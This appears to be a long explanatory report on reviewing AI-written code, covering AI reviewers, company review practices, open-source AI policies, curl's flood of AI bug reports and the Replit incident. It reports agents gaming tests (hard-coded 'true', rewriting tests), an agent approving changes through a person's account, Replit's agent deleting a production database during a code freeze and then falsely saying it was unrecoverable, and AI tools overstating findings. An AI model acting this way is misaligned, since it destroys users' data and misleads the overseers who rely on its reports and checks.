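The value of adding a second AI reviewer depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so only 4% of all errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% still get through.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. When both checks miss a share m of the errors, the share that gets past both is:

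m² + c × m × (1 − m)

Here c is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 1 | 20% |

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested two AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude, reviewing in a new session, found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. They would have missed about 54 if their misses had been unrelated, but the correlation between their misses was roughly 0.3.

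A second review by Claude added much less, raising the total from 56 to 64. GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in this comparison, so most of the gain might have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than one from a different developer. On the items where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

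The experiment has other weaknesses. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Software decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Claude's results also varied widely, from 29 to 56 errors across rounds of review. The estimate of 0.3 is therefore rough, though two models trained on much the same public code are unlikely to be completely independent.

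Models also make similar mistakes outside code review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, models choosing among them at random would agree about a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If code review follows the same pattern, better models will miss fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of the errors the first misses.

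A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A team that ignored problems reported by only one AI reviewer would similarly discard some correct findings. If it investigated every finding instead, it would have to deal with every reviewer's false alarms.

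People may be a more independent check on AI than another AI is. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research on test writing in which the errors of AI-written checks clustered tightly, while people's errors varied widely. Reviewers keep that advantage only if they form an opinion before reading the AI's comments.

### The argument over reading every line

Osmani once advised developers to review every line of AI-written code but has since changed position. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) argues that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to release it, but that careful human reading is no longer the only way to review it. By 2026 Osmani was working on Claude Code at Anthropic, according to *Profile of a curious engineer*, and he acknowledges this kind of interest in the essay.

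The argument for no longer reading every line starts with the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Osmani thinks nobody reads eight times as much code carefully. The argument also holds that people can trust code they haven't read. They already rely on older programs that generate code, because experts can certify those programs. An AI doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so Osmani would put the trust in the checks around it. On this view, how soon a team can stop reading depends on how much effort it takes to check unread code and to undo any failure the checks miss.

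The premise about volume is probably true, but it shows only that careful reading has become rare. A team could also respond by merging less code. In June, Osmani cited figures from GitClear, which analyses developers' output. Daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. If much of the additional code adds little, a team would lose less than it seems by leaving some of it out.

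Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, follows the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Martin points out that human review never guaranteed bug-free software, so teams always had to decide how many rounds were worth paying for, and AI has made each round very cheap. AI can also fix the bugs that get through. Martin still writes the requirements and tests the finished product as a user would. Between those two steps, AI reviewers built on different models are each given different material, such as only the diff or only the requirements.

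Repeating a review helps only if later rounds find what earlier ones missed. In Song's experiment, a repeated review in the same session did significantly worse than a single review in a new one. Bugs that are easy to repair can also still do harm. Martin's example is a service that reports live American football scores, where users would soon notice a wrong score and an agent could correct it. But if an invoice page shows a customer's address to a stranger, a quick repair protects later customers without undoing the disclosure. Martin accepts much of this, writing that it isn't safe to stop reading code and that working faster brings some extra downtime.

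Martin also concedes that review was how people learned the codebase and kept up with one another's work. People who want to keep reading code see the loss of this knowledge as the main objection, because somebody has to understand a system when it fails in a way no agent can fix. An employee quoted in Anthropic's article describes days when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

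It is hard to measure how much understanding teams have lost. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose "comprehension audits" as a safeguard, found that by June 2026, AI-assisted changes to leading AI projects received 36% as many human comments per line as all changes had in early 2024. Changes with no trace of AI received 46% as many, so people were commenting less on everything. Atlassian reports that its AI reviewer reduced human-written comments by 35.6% across more than 1,900 repositories, and presents this as a benefit. Either result could mean that people had stopped paying attention, or that they no longer had to point out trivial mistakes.

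Another objection is that the agent that wrote the code shouldn't be the final judge of it, although nearly half of the respondents in LeadDev's survey said their organisations relied on such reviews. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites experiments in which a model reviewing its own work repeated its original errors. Blain and Noiseux's 79% shows that self-review has some use, at least when someone asks specifically about security. Starting a new session may not add much independence, since Song found no significant difference between a model's first review in the session that produced the work and its review in a new one. A different model or a person seems a better choice, but even they may miss an error if they work from the same incomplete request. A reviewer who knows only that the shop wants "a page that shows an invoice" could easily approve the faulty version.

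### Teams that have stopped requiring human review

StrongDM, a security software company, formed a team in July 2025 that later barred people from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) recounts that the team's agents soon found ways to pass tests without doing the work. Given a narrow test, an agent could write code that always returned "true". Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

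The team therefore writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase. AI judges estimate how often the software would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working copies of the outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs. The account shows that a team can work this way, but McCarthy gives no defect figures, so readers can't judge how well the software turns out. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach upends how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

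Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers, removed human review only from changes it considered low-risk, and measured the results. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, people had been approving over half of the pull requests in this codebase without comment. The company had an AI model label each change as high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security or infrastructure counted as high-risk and still needed a person's approval, while low-risk changes, such as new colours or documentation, could merge without it. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the labels before they took effect, and set limits in advance on how many changes it would accept having to undo.

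Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none, which suggests that few of them caused obvious trouble. The true revert rate for such changes could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. Engineers reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review, but this doesn't show that skipping review was safer. If review made no difference, both reverted changes would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

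Engineers could still ask for a review and may have done so for the changes that worried them, which would make the unreviewed group look safer. Changes were also reverted only if somebody noticed a problem, so an unreviewed change that let customers see one another's data would have counted as a success until then. Human review has limits too. In the one incident that led Vercel to withdraw a release, the model had labelled the change high-risk and a person had approved it.

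Intercom, which makes customer-service software, says that AI approves over 19% of the pull requests in its two main codebases with no human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that a pilot covered more than 100 such changes and none were reverted. The AI rejects large changes, which encourages engineers to submit small ones that are easier to undo. The engineer who releases a change must monitor it. Over nine months, downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled, though the company changed many other things during that time.

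Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare who wrote the code, not who reviewed it. Agents were involved in over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people wrote without them may have been unusually difficult.

These processes are faster. At Ona, another software company, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes after an agent began approving low-risk changes, according to Stark, though a person still clicks merge. But all these results come from the companies that designed the processes, some of which sell related products. None of the companies randomly assigned changes to human or AI review, which would be the best way to find out what human review was preventing.

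### What can stand in for reading?

Automated tests are the most common substitute for reading every line, but they are weak when the same AI writes both the code and the tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites research in which AI-written tests repeated the error patterns of the model that wrote the code. An agent that misses the old gift codes when writing the code won't write a test for them either. Tests that the agent can't see or change, like StrongDM's scenarios, at least prevent it from altering the tests or tailoring its code to pass them.

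Static analysis doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it can miss whole classes of flaw. Blain and Noiseux ran six widely used tools on code with 90 flaws they had proved real, and together the tools caught two. The researchers have a product to sell, and their test set consisted of flaws that product had detected, so the tools would probably do better on a broader selection. Many of the flaws involved arithmetic, which such tools are known to handle poorly.

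One of those flaws shows what formal proof can add. A program requests memory for n whole numbers, at four bytes each, but calculates the total in a space that can't hold 4,294,967,296 or more. If n is 1,073,741,825, the total is slightly too large and wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and tries to write more than a billion numbers into them, which an attacker may be able to exploit. An ordinary test would almost never try that value. A mathematical solver can find it, or prove that no harmful value exists, without trying every value.

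However, a proof covers only the property someone chose to check. A solver might prove that the invoice page never misuses memory even though the page shows invoices to the wrong people. To catch that error, someone first has to specify that customers may see only their own invoices.

Written specifications are a way to collect such rules. A person can check a page of requirements much faster than a thousand lines of code, and tests, proofs and AI reviewers can all check the code against the same clear rules. But a rule missing from the specification is also missing from every check derived from it. Martin therefore keeps control of the requirements, but admits to not having fully solved how to keep them accurate at the speed agents work.

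Gradual release can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw. The team releases a change to a small share of users, watches for errors and complaints, and restores the old version if something goes wrong. This would work fairly well for the discount-code fix. A few customers would find that their old gift codes had stopped working, and the shop could undo the change before most others noticed. It would do little for the invoice page, because people who use the page honestly would see nothing wrong. Restoring the old version also can't recover deleted data or undo a disclosure.

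Having people review only risky changes makes better use of their time. After Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns also rose, from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers had fewer changes to read, though a shift in the mix of changes may also have contributed to these results.

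The main difficulty is deciding which changes are risky. Vercel's model labelled 92% of security changes as high-risk and the other 8% as low-risk, although separate rules protected certain files. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. Anthropic's AI reviewer caught the problem, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

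Cloudflare doesn't consider its AI review system a replacement for human review, because AI reviewers often lack information about why engineers designed software as they did or what else depends on it. The discount-code fix, for example, changes one line and touches no file that looks security-related, so Cloudflare's rules would assign it two agents, the minimum. Neither agent would have a record of the gift codes from three years ago unless somebody had written them down.

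## What rules do open-source projects set for AI-written code?

Companies like Cloudflare and Vercel can decide which changes a person must read because they employ the people who submit and review the code. Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and change, and many pull requests come from strangers. The maintainers, often volunteers, can't tell these strangers how to work, but they can publish conditions for accepting contributions.

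Most open-source projects have no AI policy. A study by Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found one in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

The council of Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system, voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to ban AI-assisted contributions. The rule Górny (2024) announced makes it "expressly forbidden" to contribute any content created "with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. It covers documentation as well as code, including work that a person wrote with only some help from AI. In August 2025, zyxhere (2025) quoted the same words as Gentoo's current rule, and there is no sign that Gentoo has changed it since.

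NetBSD, another operating system, allows exceptions. Its commit guidelines describe AI-generated code as "presumed to be tainted", meaning that its licence may not allow the project to distribute it. Developers may not add such code "without prior written approval by core", the group that leads the project. This rule dates from 2024 and also appears to be in force.

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer run software made for another, has banned AI-written contributions since June 2025. According to the August 2026 text of its *Code provenance*, the project will decline any contribution "if use of AI is either known or suspected". Contributors may use AI for research or debugging as long as they don't submit its output.

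Some QEMU developers want to relax the ban. Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed in May to allow AI for mechanical changes, documentation, tests and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. The project could easily remove such changes if an AI turned out to have copied protected code. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement. Another developer, Peter Maydell, objected that a limit meant to contain legal damage should not depend on one maintainer's opinion. Maydell was also wary of AI-written documentation, because only human readers check it, whereas code has to compile and pass tests. The August version of the policy still contained the full ban.

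### Projects that hold a person responsible

Anyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it. According to the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it and take full responsibility.

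The rule came out of a summit of Linux kernel maintainers in late 2025. Levin, whose AI-written patch had helped start the debate, pushed for a written consensus there. Levin promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

LLVM, a set of tools that turn code into instructions a processor can run, has a more detailed policy. Contributors may use any tool, but they "must read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before asking anyone else to, and they must be able to answer questions about it. LLVM bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, including AI reviewers that post comments no person has checked. Many companies that use AI reviewers let them post unchecked comments every day.

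| Project | AI-written code | Who must have read it | Who answers for it | How contributors mark AI use | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Forbidden | – | – | – | The rule sets no penalty |
| NetBSD | Only with written approval | The developer who adds it | The same developer | No set label | The rule sets no penalty |
| QEMU | Forbidden | – | – | – | The project declines the change |
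| Linux kernel | Allowed | The person who submits it | The same person, by signing | An "Assisted-by" line | The document sets no penalty |
| LLVM | Allowed, except for beginners' tasks | The contributor | The contributor, as author | A note such as "Assisted-by", if AI wrote a substantial part | A request to justify the change, then a locked discussion |

The Linux kernel and LLVM both require contributors to read AI-written code themselves before a maintainer gives it the usual independent review.

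### Copyright, quality and volunteers' time

QEMU bans AI-written code mainly because of copyright. Its contributors sign the same certificate as kernel developers, and they can't honestly sign it without knowing the legal status of the code. AI models learn from code under many licences, some of which conflict with QEMU's, and courts haven't settled who owns the output. LLVM makes contributors responsible for keeping protected material out of what they submit. But a contributor who has read every line may still not recognise a passage that the AI copied from another program. Bonzini makes this point too, and rejects careful human oversight as a practical answer.

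Bonzini nevertheless thinks the legal risk is smaller than it once seemed, because projects that accept AI-assisted code have not had serious legal trouble so far. The software company Red Hat has also judged the risk acceptable. But a group of individual developers has no company lawyers to defend it, and even an unfounded dispute could distract it for a long time.

Concern about quality was a stronger reason for a total ban in 2024 than it is now. As Bonzini notes, a ban was easy to maintain when AI output was rarely usable. But better output doesn't remove the work of reviewing contributions, and may add to it by encouraging people to submit more. LLVM adopted its policy after an increase in "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

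Under LLVM's "golden rule", people should send in only changes whose benefit to the project outweighs the effort of reviewing them. Projects used to look at almost anything a stranger sent, because someone who had taken the time to write a change might become a long-term contributor. A change generated in a few minutes is much weaker evidence of interest. One reviewer in the survey by Rahman and colleagues complained of changes that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour.

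### What happened at curl

The curl project has documented this burden in unusual detail, though for bug reports rather than code. Curl transfers data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. The team therefore gives vulnerability reports top priority. It used to pay for valid ones, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

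People began asking chatbots to find security flaws and submitting whatever came back. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a May 2025 report that claimed to describe a new attack on curl and included a demonstration and debugger output. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist, and the output was fake. Stenberg admitted to wasting "far too much time" on it. The share of curl's reports that described a real vulnerability fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

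curl first tried asking reporters, on a form, whether they had used AI. Three or four said yes, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for bug reports. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project explained that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to find and invent problems. In early February, Stenberg's first figures suggested that this might not make much difference either.

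Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that bad AI reports had stopped being a problem in March, even though almost every report now used AI. The share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%, close to the earlier rate of one in six. The project had also returned in March to HackerOne, a site for receiving such reports, after a period on GitHub, which may have contributed to the improvement. But dozens of other large projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in a poll that Stenberg ran, which suggests that better AI tools were the main cause.

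Good reports were exhausting too. In April Stenberg called the situation a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). The team has to confirm each real flaw, write a fix, trace when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record for the project, and by 12 June there were 18, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Stenberg was working more than ever, was worried about teammates' health and expected to have to cut back.

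AI tools also tend to overstate what they find. A scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. In another set of 45 AI findings, Stenberg (2026) counted five real vulnerabilities (11%), 36 ordinary bugs, and three that weren't bugs. Following the advice in the remaining finding would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The set was still useful because of the ordinary bugs it identified, but a team that trusted the labels would have treated all 45 findings as emergencies.

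Stenberg now recommends AI tools for finding faults. They had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and they find problems that people overlook, such as a comment that contradicts the code beside it. The project has AI reviewers comment on pull requests in addition to human review. "They help us, they don't replace us," Stenberg writes. In February he thought people wrote far better fixes than AI did.

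Kernel developers take a different view of fixes. Under their document, anyone using an AI assistant to find bugs should now have it try to reproduce each non-trivial bug, write a fix and test it, but the assistant "must never send anything itself". This moves much of the work from the maintainer to the reporter, and it would have stopped the fake report of May 2025, since nobody can reproduce a fault in a function that doesn't exist. It would do less about the number of valid reports, because somebody still has to check each fix.

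### How reviewers decide what to read

Most projects have no AI policy, so individual reviewers make their own rules. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 code reviewers from 31 countries. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written. The researchers asked the reviewers how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated tests passed.

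| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Routine clean-up | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Improving performance | 23% | 12% |
| Login or security code | 8% | 5% |

The largest drop was for reorganised code. Tests rarely cover everything a program does, so a reviewer who accepts such a change partly relies on the author's word that nothing else has changed. An author who hasn't read the code can't give that assurance.

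The table probably overstates the penalty for AI authorship. The question about human-written changes always came first, and the one about AI placed more emphasis on explanation. People may also be stricter in surveys than at work, since the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied often merged agents' reorganisations without human review.

Among respondents, 67% want the tests to pass before they review an AI-written change in detail, 57% want a clear description, and about 42% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19% apply the same conditions regardless of who wrote the change. The most common reason to put off a review is a vague or generic AI-written description (65%), followed by very large changes and missing tests (51% each).

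Of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about effort, 57% said they gave more time and teaching to people who had visibly worked on a change. One described a change with little human work behind it as "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in". This helps explain why developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues felt that reviews had come to offer less chance to mentor.

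### Can maintainers detect undisclosed AI use?

Maintainers can recognise careless AI use fairly easily. The signs Stenberg lists include excessive politeness, perfect English, too many bullet points and excessive length. But these signs are in the text around a change, so a contributor can avoid them by writing a short description by hand. They also cast suspicion on people who used AI only to correct their English. There may be no sign of AI use in the code itself, as with Levin's kernel patch before Levin disclosed its origin.

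Maintainers who reject changes because they suspect AI use will therefore reject some human-written changes and accept some AI-written ones. In an invented example, a project that bans AI-written code receives 100 changes, 30 of them written by AI. Its maintainers suspect, and reject, 60% of the AI-written changes and 10% of the human-written ones. They reject 18 AI-written changes and 7 human-written ones, and accept the other 12 AI-written changes. More than a quarter of the rejected changes complied with the ban.

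A ban can still deter honest contributors and let tired maintainers refuse a change without a long argument. LLVM avoids much of the problem by asking whether a change is worth the effort of reviewing it, which maintainers can judge without knowing who wrote it. They label changes that aren't "extractive", which helps other reviewers decide what to skip. But LLVM has to take contributors' word that they have read the code. Reviewers can partly check this by asking questions, but someone who hasn't read the code can paste the questions into a chatbot. Stenberg has had such conversations, in which the reporter is only "a proxy for a bot".

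### Do labels change how people judge the code?

Labels probably make some reviewers less willing to accept a change. Respondents in the survey said so, and in the security-patch experiment by Iannone and colleagues, students behaved that way but professionals did not. A contributor who discloses AI use may therefore face more questions than one who uses AI without saying so. Defenders of disclosure could reply that the label is meant to prompt those questions. LLVM says it wants labels to help reviewers and doesn't intend to track which parts of its code came from AI.

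The kernel's label was less helpful to reviewers because it included the AI model's name and version but not what the model had done. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", arguing that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* asked other developers whether they agreed and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting changes, which Corbet said would seem to undermine the whole policy.

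Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested stating whether AI had helped with the design, the code or the tests. Bonzini's proposal for QEMU has a similar label, "AI-used-for", and leaves out the model's name. Reviewers can learn from such a label, but not from a model's name, that AI wrote both the code and its tests, so they know to check whether the tests prove anything.

### Do the rules keep out good newcomers?

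LLVM forbids using AI for tasks marked "good first issue", which maintainers set aside for beginners to learn the codebase. These tasks are rarely urgent, so the project loses little by waiting for a person to do them, and it may gain a future maintainer. Some contributors wanted a stricter policy overall. One, quoted by DevClass, argued that an overly permissive policy "betrays the duty of care we have to our users".

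The strongest case against bans concerns people who write English as a second language. In the QEMU debate, Michael Tsirkin called AI "super helpful for non native speakers". Developers of musl, a library that many Linux programs rely on, considered a draft rule with the opposite view. According to the draft, which zyxhere quotes, understanding a foreign language is a much smaller burden than untangling an AI's inventions. That is a fair objection to AI-written explanations of code, but it doesn't justify refusing a sound change because its author used AI to translate the description.

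Turning newcomers away can harm a project in ways it may not notice for years. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors to popular projects but made less than 2% of the recorded changes. Losing most of them would barely affect this year's code, but some might have become maintainers. In another study they cite, about 30% of people whose pull requests weren't accepted said the experience had discouraged them. Neither study was about AI, so they don't measure how many good newcomers AI rules have driven away.

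In the survey, 56% of reviewers would ask a newcomer to show that they understood their change if they suspected that it was AI-written and that the newcomer might not stay to maintain it. Only 13% would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output. But closing pull requests is the most common countermeasure in written policies, according to a study of 281 policies that Rahman and colleagues cite. This may be because respondents wanted to sound generous, or because the projects that write such rules receive the most unwanted contributions.

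A newcomer can pass most of these tests without a reputation. More than 80% of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to the first comments and to evidence of testing, while only 23% gave great weight to an active GitHub profile. Some also suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person may have open at once. If a project applied such a limit to all newcomers' pull requests, it wouldn't have to find out who used AI, and the limit would hardly affect a careful beginner with one small change. But such a limit wouldn't have helped curl much if its flood of reports came from many people who each sent one good report.

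## What do employers, AI companies and regulators require, and who answers for failures?

Employers can tell their developers which tools to use, whose approval they need and what their agents may access or change, while open-source maintainers can only refuse a stranger's contribution. AI companies depend on coding agents more than almost anyone else, and they have published a good deal about how they check the results. They also sell these agents, so when they announce that AI writes nearly all their code, they are also advertising their products.

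### How much of their own code comes from AI?

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that Claude had produced all of his code for more than two months. According to Fortune (2026), he put the share across the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI engineer, made a similar claim about personal work.

As of May 2026, Anthropic could trace more than 80% of the lines it merged into production to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders' public estimate is higher, at 90% or more, because it also counts scripts and experiments that never reach customers. Anthropic thinks the 80% figure is too low, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because ordinary programs generated some of the remaining lines.

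Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers had to approve the code. In 2024, Google's engineers explained that they calculated the share by dividing the characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. Pichai's figure may or may not use the same formula.

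| Whose code | AI's share | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into production and traced to Claude |
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | About 90% | October 2026 | The code of Claude Code itself |
| Google | 75% | April 2026 | New code, subject to engineers' approval |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30% | April 2025 | A spoken estimate by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, for code in its repositories |

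Nadella's estimate is too old to compare with the others because it predates most of the growth in agents. Even figures from the same month could mean different things. If a developer writes 20 lines by hand that decide who may see an invoice, and an agent writes 180 lines of tests, AI has written 90% of the code, but a person has written the part that protects customers. The share also doesn't measure how much of the code anyone read.

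The companies have published less about required human review. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that Codex automatically reviewed almost every pull request, and Microsoft reported in summer 2025 that its AI reviewer took part in more than 90% of the company's pull requests. Neither figure shows how many changes a person also read. Anthropic has given the fullest account, but it covers only one team.

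### Zero, one or two people

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Morgan Lunt, 2026) describes the path of a typical change. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff without seeing the session that produced it. Anthropic's AI reviewer then looks for bugs, and a separate review looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

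An AI classifier then rates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval. Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers do, and the team releases it gradually so they can quickly withdraw a faulty feature.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Anthropic's AI reviewer still doesn't approve changes, but that matters less when the classifier can exempt a change from human approval.

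Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests. The falling share is encouraging, though better models could explain some of it. The team tracks reverts and incidents to check that saving reviewers' time isn't causing harm, but neither number would reflect a flaw that nobody notices, as at Vercel.

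Reading every line would be very hard at Anthropic's current pace. In its main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Wang considers "did a human read the code?" an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That is reasonable if the team can predict what could go wrong, but human reviewers are most useful when they notice a problem nobody predicted, such as the old gift codes.

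The team loses some understanding of its code by working this fast. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. That was probably true of many large programs before AI, but somebody had usually understood each part well enough to write it. The article also mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night, far more than a colleague could follow.

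Every AI reviewer in the process is also Claude, and the developer paddo objects to this in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026). In 51 cases from paddo's own records, a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. These records come from one developer and don't show how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found. But they are consistent with Song's experiment, in which a model from another AI developer added more than a repeat review by Claude.

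### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed records of how they used Claude Code. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a quick look.

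The engineers mostly delegated tasks whose results they could check easily or where a mistake would do little harm. They kept design decisions and anything that depended on knowing the organisation. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Some interviewees feared losing that experience because they were getting less practice at writing and criticising code.

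Anthropic's 2026 figures measure output more than supervision. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. By May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, counting a session only if the agent had clearly done the task without needing corrections. The rise probably reflects real improvement, but part of it could come from weaker checking, because people who read less of the code also correct it less.

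### Rules at other employers

Many employers still have a much stricter rule on paper. Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, surveyed 500 engineering leaders for its *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) and reports that 57% still have a person review every line of AI-written code. LeadDev, which also worked on the survey, describes this as a requirement.

It is doubtful that most of these organisations follow the rule fully. Only 29% of the leaders said they were spending more time on code review than before. If more than half of organisations read every line while AI increased the amount of code, more of them would probably report extra work. Some may use little AI or have faster reviewers, but others probably have a rule that their engineers can't follow.

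Narrower rules are easier to follow. Many employers require a second person to approve a change, and GitHub can enforce this by refusing to merge the change until someone has. An employer can also name "code owners", people who must approve any change to particular files. The online shop might make its payments team the owners of the checkout code, so that someone on that team would have to approve any change to discount codes before it went live.

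These settings fail if an agent can supply the approval. In guidance for companies that adopt its tools, Anthropic warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number. It advises employers to give every file a human owner, cancel approvals when someone adds new code, and keep the owners' login details away from agents. Keeping login details away from agents would have prevented an agent from submitting approvals through Manji's account. Anthropic's advice on separating duties is stricter than the practice of its own Claude Code team, where some changes don't need a person's approval.

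Other employers, such as Vercel and Intercom, decide how closely to review a change based on its risk. Harjot Gill, whose company CodeRabbit ships most of its low-risk changes without human review, told Kerner that changes should be sorted by how they might fail and how much they could break, "regardless of who wrote the code". Under that rule, a person's one-line change to a payment system gets more attention than a thousand lines of documentation written by an agent.

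These rules all apply to code being added to the codebase. An agent that can run commands can also do damage without submitting any code, so employers have to limit which live systems it can reach. Two well-known incidents involved this kind of access.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service for building and running software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app in a 12-day experiment. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted SaaStr's production database, which holds the live data. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

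According to SFist (2025), Lemkin's screenshots show that the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

In a post on 20 July, reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "deleted data from the production database" and said this should never be possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

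The agent had also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. That was wrong, and Lemkin soon reported in a post quoted by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, describes a rollback that includes database changes.

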